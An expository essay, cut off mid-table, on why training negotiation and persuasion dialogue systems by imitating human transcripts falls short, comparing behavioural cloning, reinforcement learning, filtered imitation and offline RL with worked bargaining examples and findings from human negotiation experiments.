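# Why imitating human dialogue is not enough to build negotiation and persuasion systems

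## Supervised dialogue training and the two tasks

Negotiation and persuasion dialogue systems are programs that converse with a person or another program to reach a deal or to change what the other side thinks or does. Engineers commonly build them through imitation training (behavioural cloning). They collect transcripts of people negotiating or persuading each other and train a neural network to assign high probability to what those people said. The resulting systems write fluent English, but researchers have repeatedly found that they bargain poorly.

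*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two programs, Alice and Bob, had to divide two books, a hat and three balls. Each had private point values for the items, adding up to 10. For Bob, which was trained by imitation, the hat was worth 7 points, each ball 1 point and the books nothing. Alice asked for the balls, the hat and a book. Bob offered the balls and one book, a sensible split that would have given each side 7 points. Alice then wrote "i will take the balls and hat", and Bob answered "deal". Alice scored 8 and Bob scored 0, which is what Bob would have scored with no agreement.

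Why would a negotiator trained on human dialogue make a good counter-offer and then, one turn later, give up the only item that has value to it? Would more of the same training help?

### Learning from transcripts

Most early systems of this kind were sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) models, neural networks that read one sequence of words and produce another. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used this design to translate English into French. One network condenses the English sentence into a list of numbers. A second network then produces the French one word at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the English sentence and the French words so far. *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) applied the same method to conversation, with the dialogue so far as the input and the next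 reply as the output.

A negotiator's input also has to include what the speaker wants. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues ran the first large test of the method on Alice and Bob's item-division game in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). They turned every human dialogue into two training examples, one from each player's side. Each example starts with six numbers, the count and value of each type of item, followed by the words of the dialogue and markers for who wrote them.

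Training then goes word by word. Suppose a buyer in a transcript wrote "I can pay 70". The model receives the history *h* and computes a probability for "I". It then receives "I" as well and computes a probability for "can", and so on to the end of the reply. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the words the human actually wrote:

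loss = − log p(w₁ | h) − log p(w₂ | h, w₁) − … − log p(wₙ | h, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a word the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a word it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. After each batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the loss slightly. After training, the model has no human reply to compare with, so it selects a word using its own probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats the process.

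Minimizing this loss does not train the model to earn more points or get better prices. A reply counts the same whether the player who wrote it finished with 10 points or none. Lewis and colleagues add a second term for the final division of the items, but that term also measures how well the model predicts the division, not how many points the division earns.

The omission does little harm in translation. The human translations in the training data are usually good, so a model that makes them probable does what its users want. Sutskever and colleagues trained a system on 12 million sentence pairs, and it scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system of the older type. Small talk is similar. When a user typed "how are you?", the model that Vinyals and Le trained on film subtitles answered "i'm good", which is what most people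 say and an adequate reply.

Supervised training is an imperfect fit even for casual conversation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) point out that seq2seq models tend to answer "I don't know" to almost anything, because such replies are frequent in the data and fit nearly every context. When they had two copies of a baseline model talk to each other, the copies got stuck exchanging "See you later". Vinyals and Le had conceded that human communication typically has a longer-term objective than predicting the next step.

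### Two tasks with a result at the end

In a negotiation, two or more parties with different interests talk to reach an agreement they can all accept. In persuasion, one party tries to change another's attitudes or behaviour, for example to obtain a donation to charity. The survey *Social Influence Dialogue Systems* (Chawla, Shi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes both tasks from those such as booking a restaurant table, where the program and the user want the same thing. In negotiation and persuasion, their goals may differ or openly conflict.

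Another difficulty is that success is measured at the end of the dialogue, by the agreed price, the donation or the change of opinion. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that dialogues average 6.6 turns in the item-division data, 9.2 in a set of price negotiations over Craigslist listings and 10.4 in a set of charity appeals. A reply that helps to bring about success, such as refusing an offer, may look unhelpful when it is made.

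The sale of a used bicycle illustrates the usual measures for negotiation. The buyer will pay at most $100, and the seller will accept no less than $60. These limits are their reservation prices, and neither knows the other's. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, and they divide the $40 gap, called the surplus. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) defines the buyer's share of the surplus as (b − p)/(b − s), where b is the buyer's reservation price, s is the seller's, and p is the agreed price. At $90, the buyer gets 10/40, or 25%, and the seller gets 75%. At $70, the shares are reversed.

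A negotiation that ends without a sale is a walkaway, and both sides get nothing. The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, and it should be read together with surplus share. A buyer who always settles at $90 averages 25% of the surplus. A buyer who insists on $70 averages 37.5% if sellers agree half the time, but only about 19% if they agree one time in four, which is worse than always settling at $90. A higher deal rate is not always better. If the buyer's limit were $50, no price would suit both sides and walking away would be correct. This is true of roughly 35% of the scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues generate.

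A deal is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one side better off without making the other worse off. When price is the only issue, every price from $60 to $100 meets this condition, because the seller loses every dollar the buyer saves. With a second issue, some deals can fail it. Suppose delivery would cost the seller $5 and is worth $20 to the buyer. A sale at $80 without delivery leaves each side $20 ahead. A sale at $90 with delivery leaves the buyer $30 ahead and the seller $25 ahead, so the first deal was not Pareto-optimal, but the two sides can find the second only if one of them mentions delivery.

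### Training on results

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on how its dialogues end. The model is called a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible reply in each situation. It completes a dialogue with a partner, usually another model standing in for a human, and then receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reward a buyer with its surplus share, so the buyer of the bicycle would earn 0.75 at $70, 0.25 at $90 and 0 after a walkaway. An offer above the buyer's own limit ends the dialogue with a penalty of −1. Over many dialogues, training makes replies from better-than-average dialogues more probable and replies from worse ones less probable.

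Imitation training therefore teaches a model to predict what a person would say, while RL teaches it to choose replies that lead to good results. Suppose the seller asks $90 and most buyers in the transcripts accept. An imitation model will learn to accept. If a counter-offer of $65 leads on average to a sale at $75, RL will make the counter-offer more probable, even if few buyers made one. But RL can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes produces, which is one reason most projects begin with imitation. Li and colleagues, for instance, start RL from a network trained with supervised learning because it already produces plausible replies.

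Another remedy is to separate the choice of strategy from the wording. A strategy model first selects a dialogue act, a short label such as propose(price=65), and a generator then puts the act into words. Engineers can train the strategy model by imitation, RL or both.

### The argument and its premises

The survey by Chawla and colleagues makes the case against pure imitation in its most direct form. The average human, they write, often shows "sub-optimal strategic behaviors" in these tasks, and standard seq2seq training on human dialogues is therefore "fundamentally insufficient". Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

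1. Imitation training reproduces the behaviour of the demonstrators, the people or models whose dialogues it copies, and this includes their strategy as well as their wording.
2. The demonstrators bargain and persuade less well than is attainable.
3. Training on outcomes, an explicit strategy model, or a combination of the two gets closer to what is attainable.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that imitation alone will not be enough. Premise 3 concerns the remedy, and it could be false even if the other two are true. Each premise can be tested separately.

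To test premise 1, researchers can compare a model with its own demonstrators on the same scenarios. Bob is awkward evidence here because Lewis and colleagues report that the human players in the item-division data averaged 6.0 points out of 10, and a faithful copy of them would seldom settle for zero. Chawla and colleagues (2023) attribute the problem to the data. About 80% of the human dialogues end in agreement, so the model tends to agree whatever the terms. Lewis and colleagues give another reason, which is that there are fewer ways to accept than to make a new offer. If people accept 40% of the time and otherwise counter in twenty different wordings at 3% each, the most probable reply is acceptance, even though most people would have countered. On either account, the model has learned how often people agree better than it has learned when they agree. This is a fault in the copying,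 and stronger demonstrators would not necessarily fix it.

Premise 2 concerns particular demonstrators, not people in general, and the survey offers little support for it. Chawla and colleagues cite an article in *Military Review* on negotiating in the Middle East and a book on negotiation and gender, both older than the crowdsourced bargaining datasets that the models copy. The shortfall is easiest to measure in the item-division game, where a computer can list every possible division and check how far the human deals fall below the best ones. No such list exists when the parties bargain over a single price, because the best attainable result depends on the partner. The same hard line will win $70 from one seller and make another walk away. Persuasion has no natural upper limit, so the only available test is to compare one persuader with another.

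The cleanest way to test premise 3 is to take two copies of the same imitation model, train one further on outcomes, and test both against the same partners, preferably humans. There are reasons to expect mixed results. Chawla and colleagues themselves warn in their survey that RL is unlikely to be enough when the reward is restrictive. RL also does not remove the influence of the transcripts. *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (2021) reports that agents trained with both RL and imitation could still be too compromising when the human data contained few disagreements.

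### The question for current language models

A developer in 2026 would normally start from a large language model rather than an untrained network. Such a model first learns to imitate people by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human-written text. It is then trained further, typically on examples of good answers and on human ratings of its replies. It has therefore had some training on outcomes, but the outcome was a rater's approval of an answer, not the terms of a deal.

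This has not made the models good bargainers by default. Liu and colleagues found that existing models playing the buyer often gave in within the first few turns, revealed their price limits or exceeded their own budgets to close a deal. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of behaviour to assistant training, which favours openness and agreement. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the earlier pre-training stage, whose objectives they say reward fluency and agreeableness. The first explanation seems more natural, since predicting text does not in itself favour agreeable text. But the models in these studies had generally gone through both stages, so we cannot tell from their failures which stage was responsible.

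It is still unclear what the further training should consist of, and imitation remains a candidate. Hua and colleagues trained a small model on six negotiation and scheduling tasks. RL on outcomes was sufficient by itself in four of them. It failed on Craigslist price negotiation because the model rarely tried the ambitious opening offers that the task rewards, and it worked only after the model had imitated examples containing them. Bergemann and colleagues also used imitation followed by RL. Imitating selected negotiations raised the model's share of the surplus but lowered its deal rate, and RL then did the reverse.

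## What a model learns when it matches human behaviour

The first premise, that imitation training reproduces the demonstrators' strategy, follows from the loss itself. Let p(a | h) be the share of demonstrators who give reply *a* after the dialogue history *h*, and let q(a | h) be the probability that the model gives to the same reply. With enough data, the average loss at *h* is

− Σ p(a | h) log q(a | h) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

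where the sum runs over all possible replies. H(p), the entropy, measures how varied the human replies are, and training cannot change it. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the human ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each reply exactly as often as people do. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the same loss for fine-tuning large language models on expert answers, so the result applies to them as well.

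A model that copies human replies perfectly also produces each whole dialogue as often as the demonstrators did, provided it meets the same mix of partners and scenarios. This is because the probability of a dialogue is the product of the probabilities of the agent's replies and the partner's replies, and a perfect copy leaves the agent's part unchanged. The average reward is therefore the same. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for data from several experts in *Transcendence*. The copy's reward is the average of the experts' rewards, so at least one expert does as well or better. If one seller averages 30% of the surplus and another averages 50%, a model that copies both in equal measure averages 40%. By the same reasoning, a copy of a strong negotiator will also be strong, whether the original is a person or another model.

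Zhan and colleagues describe supervised learning as mimicking average human behaviour. This description is accurate for the model's earnings, which match the human average, but can mislead readers about its replies, which vary as people's do. If half the sellers counter at $70 and half at $90, a model that matches them will counter at $70 half the time and $90 the other half, but never at $80.

Real models copy imperfectly, and the loss takes no account of how serious each error is. In a seller's reply, "Sounds good, I can do 80", halving the probability of "good" in favour of "great" raises the loss by 0.69. Halving the probability of "80" in favour of "60" raises it by the same amount, but that error can cost the seller $20. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) make the same complaint about summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where likelihood training does not distinguish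 between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym. Only one of the six words in the seller's reply sets the price, and a network can often lower its loss more by getting better at the other five.

### A seller with an offer of $60

Suppose a seller has a reservation price of $40 and a buyer offers $60. Accepting gains the seller $20. If the seller counters at $80, the buyer agrees with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves, so countering gains 0.7 × $40 = $28 on average, $8 more than accepting. In the transcripts, sellers in this position accept 40% of the time, always with the word "Deal". They counter 60% of the time, using six phrasings that each make up 10% of all replies.

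A perfect copy that samples from these probabilities earns 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 28 = $24.80 on average, the same as the people. RL would make all six counter-offers more probable and "Deal" less probable, which would raise the average towards $28.

More imitation training would not close the gap, because the loss rises as the bargaining improves. The perfect copy has an average loss of 1.75. A model that says "Deal" 1% of the time and divides the rest equally among the six counter-offers earns $27.92, but its loss is 2.92. A developer who selected models by their loss would reject the better negotiator.

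The result also depends on decoding, the rule for turning probabilities into a reply. Lewis and colleagues noted that there are fewer ways to accept than to make a new offer. Here "Deal" has a probability of 0.4 and no counter-offer has more than 0.1, so a system that always gives the most likely reply accepts every time and earns $20. It does worse than the average demonstrator, although it has learned the demonstrators' behaviour perfectly. It earns $8 less than the best strategy would, $3.20 because of the demonstrators' strategy and $4.80 because of the decoding.

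In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), Holtzman, West and colleagues documented the same competition between wordings in multiple-choice tests. When they asked for the most populous nation in North America, the language model GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A.". They corrected for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a generic prompt. The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions and lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another.

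Many systems choose the most likely word at each step instead of the most likely sentence, which can change the outcome again. If all six counter-offers began with "I", that word would have a probability of 0.6 and the system would counter, but if they began with six different words, it would accept. The seller's average would be $20 or $28 depending on how people happened to start their sentences.

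Dialogue acts remove this problem. A strategy model that chooses between accept and counter assigns them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, so it picks the counter-offer and earns $28, even if it was trained only by imitation. Some of the benefit of an explicit strategy model may therefore come from adding up the probability for each move before choosing one, rather than from better strategy.

### When a copy beats the people it copied

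The example can also be used against the argument. If everyone who counters uses the same sentence, that sentence has a probability of 0.6. A system that picks the likeliest sentence will then always counter and earn $28, compared with $24.80 for the average demonstrator. It bargains better than the average person without any training on rewards, because most people made the better choice and picking the likeliest sentence excludes the worse one.

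Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model outperforms every expert in its data. This is a stricter standard than beating the average. If 60% of the sellers in the example always countered, the copy would only match them. Zhang and colleagues prove that a copy cannot beat its best expert when it samples from the probabilities it learned, as it does at a temperature setting of 1. The proof does not apply at low temperatures, which shift probability towards the likeliest replies. Near 0, the model almost always gives the likeliest reply, which they show amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

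Researchers tested the idea on chess by training models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below a ceiling of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were not given the board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500 against the chess program Stockfish. For the model with the lowest ceiling, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, mostly through large improvements in a few positions. This fits the explanation that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and blunder in different ways.

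The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. They also found that the stronger group's moves varied less. They say the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

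In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the conditions more closely using invented facts. Each simulated expert knew a random subset of the facts and was wrong about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but stayed close to the level of a single expert at a temperature of 1. The improvement required the experts' errors to be independent. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people who know little about a topic often share the same misconceptions, in which case a majority vote may not help.

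Shared errors seem more likely in bargaining. If most sellers settle too early because refusing an offer is awkward, their errors are all in the same direction. If the proportions in the example were reversed, so that 60% accept and 40% counter, the average demonstrator would earn $23.20, but the majority vote would be to accept and would earn $20, however the counter-offers are worded. Sampling the model at a low temperature would likewise make it accept almost every time.

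Abreu and colleagues describe another route to transcendence: learning each kind of situation from the people who handle it best. This works only if skilled people appear more often in the situations they are good at. Negotiation transcripts may show a little of this pattern. People who give in easily have settled by the eighth turn, so a model learns its late replies mainly from tougher bargainers, though it still learns its response to the first offer from everyone.

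In summarization, models that imitate people at a low temperature can do worse or better than their demonstrators. Stiennon and colleagues trained models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and sampled from the models at a temperature of 0. Judges preferred a large imitation model's summaries to the human ones in 43% of comparisons. After RL with a reward based on human preferences, they preferred the summaries of a model a tenth of the size in 61%. Longer summaries explained part of RL's advantage, but not most of it. On news articles, an imitation model did surpass the human summaries it was trained on. Those summaries were weak, though, and judges also preferred the article's first three sentences to them.

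### Copying only the successful dialogues

A simpler fix is filtered imitation, in which the developer ranks the dialogues by outcome, discards those with poor outcomes and trains the model to imitate the rest. This method uses the reward without RL.

In the original example, filtering dialogues by outcome works well if the filter is strict. The best recorded outcome is a gain of $40, and every dialogue with that outcome contains a counter-offer, so a model trained on those dialogues always counters and earns $28 on average. Now suppose that buyers agree to $80 only 40% of the time, while the sellers behave as before. A counter-offer is now worth 0.4 × $40 = $16 on average, which is less than the $20 from accepting. But the model still learns to counter, because the filter removes every dialogue in which the buyer walked away.

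A milder filter keeps every dialogue that ended in a deal. Out of 100 sellers in the harder market, 40 accept and 24 counter successfully, so the model accepts in 40 of 64 cases and earns $18.50, which is more than the people earn but less than $20. In the easier market, the same filter lowers earnings slightly because it removes failed counter-offers but no acceptances.

| How the system is built | Average gain if 70% of buyers agree to $80 | Average gain if 40% agree |
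|---|---|---|
| Sample from a copy of all dialogues | $24.80 | $17.60 |
| Give the copy's likeliest sentence ("Deal") | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Copy only dialogues that ended in a deal | $24.10 | $18.50 |
| Copy only dialogues that gained $40 | $28.00 | $16.00 |
| Maximize average reward | $28.00 | $20.00 |

Choosing the most likely sentence and applying the strict filter each give the best result in one market, but only by accident. Neither method depends on how often counter-offers fail, so each behaves the same way in both markets.

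Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found this fault in a related method. That method gives a model the final score as an extra input during training, then asks for a high score when the model is in use. In their simplest test, one action always earned 1 point, and two others were gambles that lost on average. A third of the recorded episodes that earned 1 point came from a lucky gamble. A model that copied those episodes would gamble a third of the time and average −0.17, however much data it had. They list conversation among the real tasks in which chance affects the outcome in this way.

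They also prove when the method is safe: the result it selects for must not depend on luck, so that the selected episodes show the environment responding as it normally would. Their own method, ESPER, groups episodes by how the agent behaved, averages the results within each group and trains on the averages. In the seller's case, it would group successful and failed counter-offers together and score them all at $16. On the board game Connect Four, it scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for the method that used raw scores.

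From the seller's point of view, a buyer's answer in a real negotiation is only partly luck. Some buyers will pay more than others, and a strict filter also selects for sellers who happened to meet those buyers. After imitating selected negotiations, Bergemann and colleagues' language models gained a larger share of the surplus but closed fewer deals. That change is in the direction this reasoning predicts, although other features of the selection could have had the same effect.

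### Estimating what a reply is worth

Offline RL also learns from the failures. Like imitation, it trains on recorded dialogues, but it estimates the value of each reply, which is the average reward that follows it. In the harder market, 60 sellers countered, of whom 24 gained $40 and 36 gained nothing. The estimated value of a counter-offer is (24 × $40)/60 = $16, which is less than the $20 for accepting, so the system accepts. With data from the 70% market, the same calculation would have led it to counter.

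In longer dialogues, the method can combine parts of different transcripts. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) applies a standard rule to recorded price negotiations: the value of a reply is any immediate reward plus the value of the best next reply, averaged over the partner's answers. Suppose one seller made a good counter-offer but gave in a turn later, while another reached a similar position and held firm. The rule can credit the first seller's counter-offer with the result of holding firm. The system can then learn to make that counter-offer and hold firm, a sequence that imitating either transcript would not produce because it appears in neither.

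Taking the best next reply also creates the method's main weakness. The model has learned values only for replies in the data, and its estimates for other sentences can be far too high, so a search for the highest value will find those overestimates. Verma and colleagues reduce this problem by having a language model trained on human bargaining propose five sentences. They combine these with five possible prices, score each combination and choose among them, favouring high scores. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) describes another solution, which uses the learned values to adjust an imitation model's probabilities directly. Both methods keep an imitation model to guard against nonsensical replies.

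Dialogue also makes it hard to separate luck from skill, because most conversation histories occur only once. A neural network therefore has to pool results from dialogues it treats as similar, and the accuracy of its estimates depends on how well it groups them.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the guarantees for the two approaches. When rewards over a whole episode add up to at most 1, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most about

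imitation: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N

offline RL: √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N

leaving out constants and logarithms. N is the amount of data, S the number of distinct situations and H the effective length of the task. C* measures how thinly the data cover the best policy. If the best seller always counters and the people counter 60% of the time, C* is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. It equals 1 when the demonstrators already behave optimally.

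The first term for imitation does not contain N, so more transcripts do not reduce it. This term corresponds to the seller who stays at $24.80. Both terms for offline RL shrink with more data. When C* equals 1, the first imitation term disappears. Kumar and colleagues show that in this case, no method using only recorded data can have a substantially better worst-case guarantee than imitation.

Several conditions favour offline RL. One is that the outcome depends on a few critical moments, while most other choices do little harm. Another is that the data are noisy but still cover the good moves, in which case the shortfall grows with √H instead of H. In three simulated robot tasks, imitation of expert demonstrations succeeded between 14.5% and 33.2% of the time, while offline RL with the same amount of data from a noisier expert succeeded between 85.7% and 92.4%. Without careful tuning, however,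 offline RL generally did worse than imitation. In one maze task it reached the goal 20.8% of the time, compared with 53.2% for imitation.

Negotiation fits these conditions fairly well. Agreeing to a deal too early usually matters more than a clumsy greeting because it cannot be taken back, the reward comes at the end, and the demonstrators vary widely. But the dialogues are short, which reduces the benefit seen on long tasks, and the coverage of the data limits what a model can learn. If hardly anyone in the transcripts refuses a poor offer, the model has little data for estimating the value of refusing.

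### Small mistakes and unfamiliar situations

The analysis of the seller assumed a perfect copy. An imperfect copy has a further problem, because each reply changes the situation the next reply must address. Suppose a seller model mistakenly answers a $60 offer with "I could do 45". Few human sellers have undercut a buyer's offer, so the transcripts contain almost no examples of what to say next, and the model's next reply is also more likely to be wrong.

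Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how far such errors can compound. Let J be the expected total cost of a policy over T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. If the learned policy π departs from the demonstrator π* with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator meets, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most ε, and in the worst case every step from then on costs 1. Over T steps this adds at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which is no more than T²ε. With ten replies and a 2% error rate, mistakes that didn't affect later replies would add a cost of 0.2, while the bound is 2. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems do show this quadratic growth.

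Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learned policy act, asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. The extra loss then grows with uTε, where u is the largest loss a single mistake can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a negotiation system, people would have to write replies for a seller who has just asked for less than the buyer offered. If the seller had already said "deal", even they could not undo the mistake. DAgger also measures success against the expert's behaviour, so it makes the copy more accurate but does not improve the expert's strategy.

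The quadratic bound probably overstates the danger for dialogue. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) re-examined imitation with the logarithmic loss that language models use. They proved that the amount of data needed to match the demonstrator need not grow with the length of the task if the total reward is bounded and the class of models is not too complex. A negotiation rewarded once, at the end, meets the first condition. Their main analysis assumes that the network can represent the demonstrator exactly. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies worse, and in simplified language experiments length made little difference. The demonstrator in these proofs can be any policy, good or bad, so even the most favourable theory of imitation guarantees only that a model can match the people in the transcripts.

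*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion, that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Its setting is closer to steering a robot than to choosing words from a fixed vocabulary, so the result is less relevant to dialogue.

RL has one advantage even when the human demonstrators are good. The model learns from its own outputs, so it practises in the situations its mistakes create. This may help explain why RL often copes better with unfamiliar inputs. In *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), RL consistently beat supervised fine-tuning on legal translation, even though good human examples exist for that task. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment on medical multiple-choice questions in which RL was 8 percentage points more accurate than supervised fine-tuning on questions unlike the training data. These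 results are evidence about robustness, but they cannot show that RL finds better bargaining strategies, because the tasks have no opponent.

RL can improve on direct training even when both start from the same records. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why this happens in training on human preferences, although passing the data through a reward model can only lose information. Of the explanations they tested, they found most support for a gap between generating and verifying. A good answer may be hard to produce but easy to recognize, so a model can learn the simpler task of judging from the data and use it to narrow the search for answers.

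This gap is extreme in bargaining, where calculating a deal's value takes one subtraction but finding the replies that lead to the deal is hard. RL against a live or simulated partner also isn't limited to the information in the transcripts, because each new dialogue shows how the partner responds to replies that the transcripts may lack. A simulated partner's responses are useful only to the extent that a person would have responded the same way.

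## How well people bargain: laboratory experiments and eBay

A perfect copy of human negotiators earns what they earn, so the case against imitation depends on how far people fall short of what they could have earned. Records of real negotiations seldom show this shortfall. Selling a bicycle for $80 may be a good or poor deal for the seller, depending on the lowest price the seller would have accepted and the highest the buyer would have paid, which neither wrote down. Psychologists avoid this problem by running invented negotiations and telling each participant privately what every outcome is worth.

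### Points for every outcome

In a typical experiment, two people play a job candidate and a recruiter. Each receives a private table that assigns points to every possible outcome on every issue. They talk, agree on terms or fail to, and record the result. The researcher has both tables and, as in the item-division game, can count the points the pair missed. Here is a small invented example:

| Issue | Possible terms | Candidate's points | Recruiter's points |
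|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 30, 20 or 10 days | 40, 20 or 0 | 0, 5 or 10 |
| Start date | September, July or May | 10, 5 or 0 | 0, 20 or 40 |
| City | Boston, half in each, or Chicago | 20, 10 or 0 | 20, 10 or 0 |

A pair that meets in the middle on every issue agrees on 20 days of holiday, a July start and a job split between the cities, and each side earns 35 points. But holiday matters more to the candidate, and the start date matters more to the recruiter. If they choose Boston and each gives way on the issue it cares less about, each earns 60.

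Negotiation researchers call the first two issues integrative because the sides want opposite things but weight the issues differently, so both can gain from a trade. The city is a compatible issue, on which both sides want the same outcome. A single price is a distributive issue, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Of the 25 points each side loses by compromising, 15 come from the missed trade and 10 from the city.

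Negotiators can fail to agree on a city even when both prefer Boston and either could say so. The psychologist Leigh Thompson ran a simulation with eight issues, including two on which both sides preferred the same outcome. For at least one of those two issues, 39% of pairs failed to agree on that outcome. Many who did agree on it wrongly believed that they had beaten the other side.

### Expecting a conflict that isn't there

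Two people sometimes settle for something neither wants. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, looked for the cause in what negotiators believe about each other. In two studies, they compared participants' judgements of the other side's interests with the real ones. Most participants began by expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. They learned about the possible joint gains as they talked, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. A substantial number never noticed that they and the other party wanted the same thing.

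The studies distinguish two mistakes. A negotiator who makes the fixed-sum error assumes that both sides weight the issues equally, and so misses the trade of holiday for start date. The incompatibility error is to assume that the other side wants Chicago. Thompson and Hastie found that the two errors appeared unrelated, so a negotiator who has spotted the trade may still miss the agreement on the city.

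In a companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, the same researchers found the fixed-sum assumption in numerical estimates, in rating scales and in the comments of participants who thought aloud. Many participants dropped the assumption during the negotiation, but those who continued to miss or underestimate the joint gains did worse.

Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments on agreements that are worse for both sides than another readily available one. They concluded that such agreements are pervasive, and that people sometimes accept them even after realizing that their interests are compatible, so a faulty belief is only part of the explanation. A dialogue system would therefore have to work out what its partner wants and also act on it, and human transcripts contain examples of people who did not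 act on it.

Selecting demonstrators by personality may not help much. In *Negotiation behavior and outcomes*, a review of the experimental literature, Thompson (1990) found that personality and individual differences seemed to play a minimal role in bargaining behaviour. She suggested that similar participants and tightly constrained situations could have hidden larger differences.

*Team negotiation* (Thompson, Peterson and Brodt, 1996) found that when at least one side was a team instead of a single person, joint profit was higher, the sides exchanged more information, and they judged each other's interests more accurately. Teams of friends did worse than teams of people who were not friends. People can therefore reach better agreements than they do when bargaining one against one, and a developer would probably get better material to copy from teams of people who are not friends than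 from pairs of individuals.

### Why laboratory negotiators agree so often

Experiments also influence the behaviour they measure. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, searched the text of more than 175 negotiation exercises used by researchers and business schools. Words indicating agreement appeared 3,055 times, and words indicating a breakdown appeared 232 times. In some exercises, participants face heavy losses if they fail to agree, and the person running the session may tell them to make a great deal.

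In two common exercises, the range of terms acceptable to both sides is 72% to 100% wide, while Schweinsberg and colleagues cite an estimate of around 5% for car purchases. With so much room in the exercises, almost any pair can agree, and participants get little practice at recognizing a deal they should refuse.

People walk away more often outside the laboratory. In a survey by Schweinsberg and colleagues, respondents said that 29% of their most recent negotiations had ended without agreement. Asked about their latest failed negotiation, they said that both sides had preferred no deal in 17% of cases, only one side had in 39%, and neither had in 44%. Counting every walkaway as a mistake would therefore be wrong in more than half of these cases.

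This affects the transcripts that dialogue models copy, because researchers usually collect them with the same type of exercise. In the item-division game, players who failed to agree got nothing, so almost any division was at least as good as none. If a model learns from such data to agree readily, that tendency may come as much from the game's rules as from the players. Changing the rules might be an easier fix than changing the training method.

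### Anchoring and the first offer

The clearest advice from research on price negotiation is about the first offer, which acts as an anchor, pulling later offers towards it. A buyer tends to counter higher when the seller opens at $120 than at $100, even if the opening price has no bearing on what the item is worth.

Psychologists have two main explanations. In the first, the buyer starts from $120 and adjusts downwards, but stops at the first figure that seems plausible. In the second, called selective accessibility, a high price makes people think of reasons that would justify it, so someone who sees a house listed at $750,000 notices the spacious garden and the oak floors.

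*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combines 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. It reports most effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the deal, moving first rather than second | g = 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.65 |
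| Value of the deal, ambitious rather than moderate first offer | g = 1.14 | 0.73 to 1.55 |
| Avoiding an impasse, ambitious rather than moderate first offer | g = −0.42 | −0.73 to −0.11 |
| Other side's satisfaction, ambitious rather than moderate first offer | g = −0.40 | −0.53 to −0.26 |

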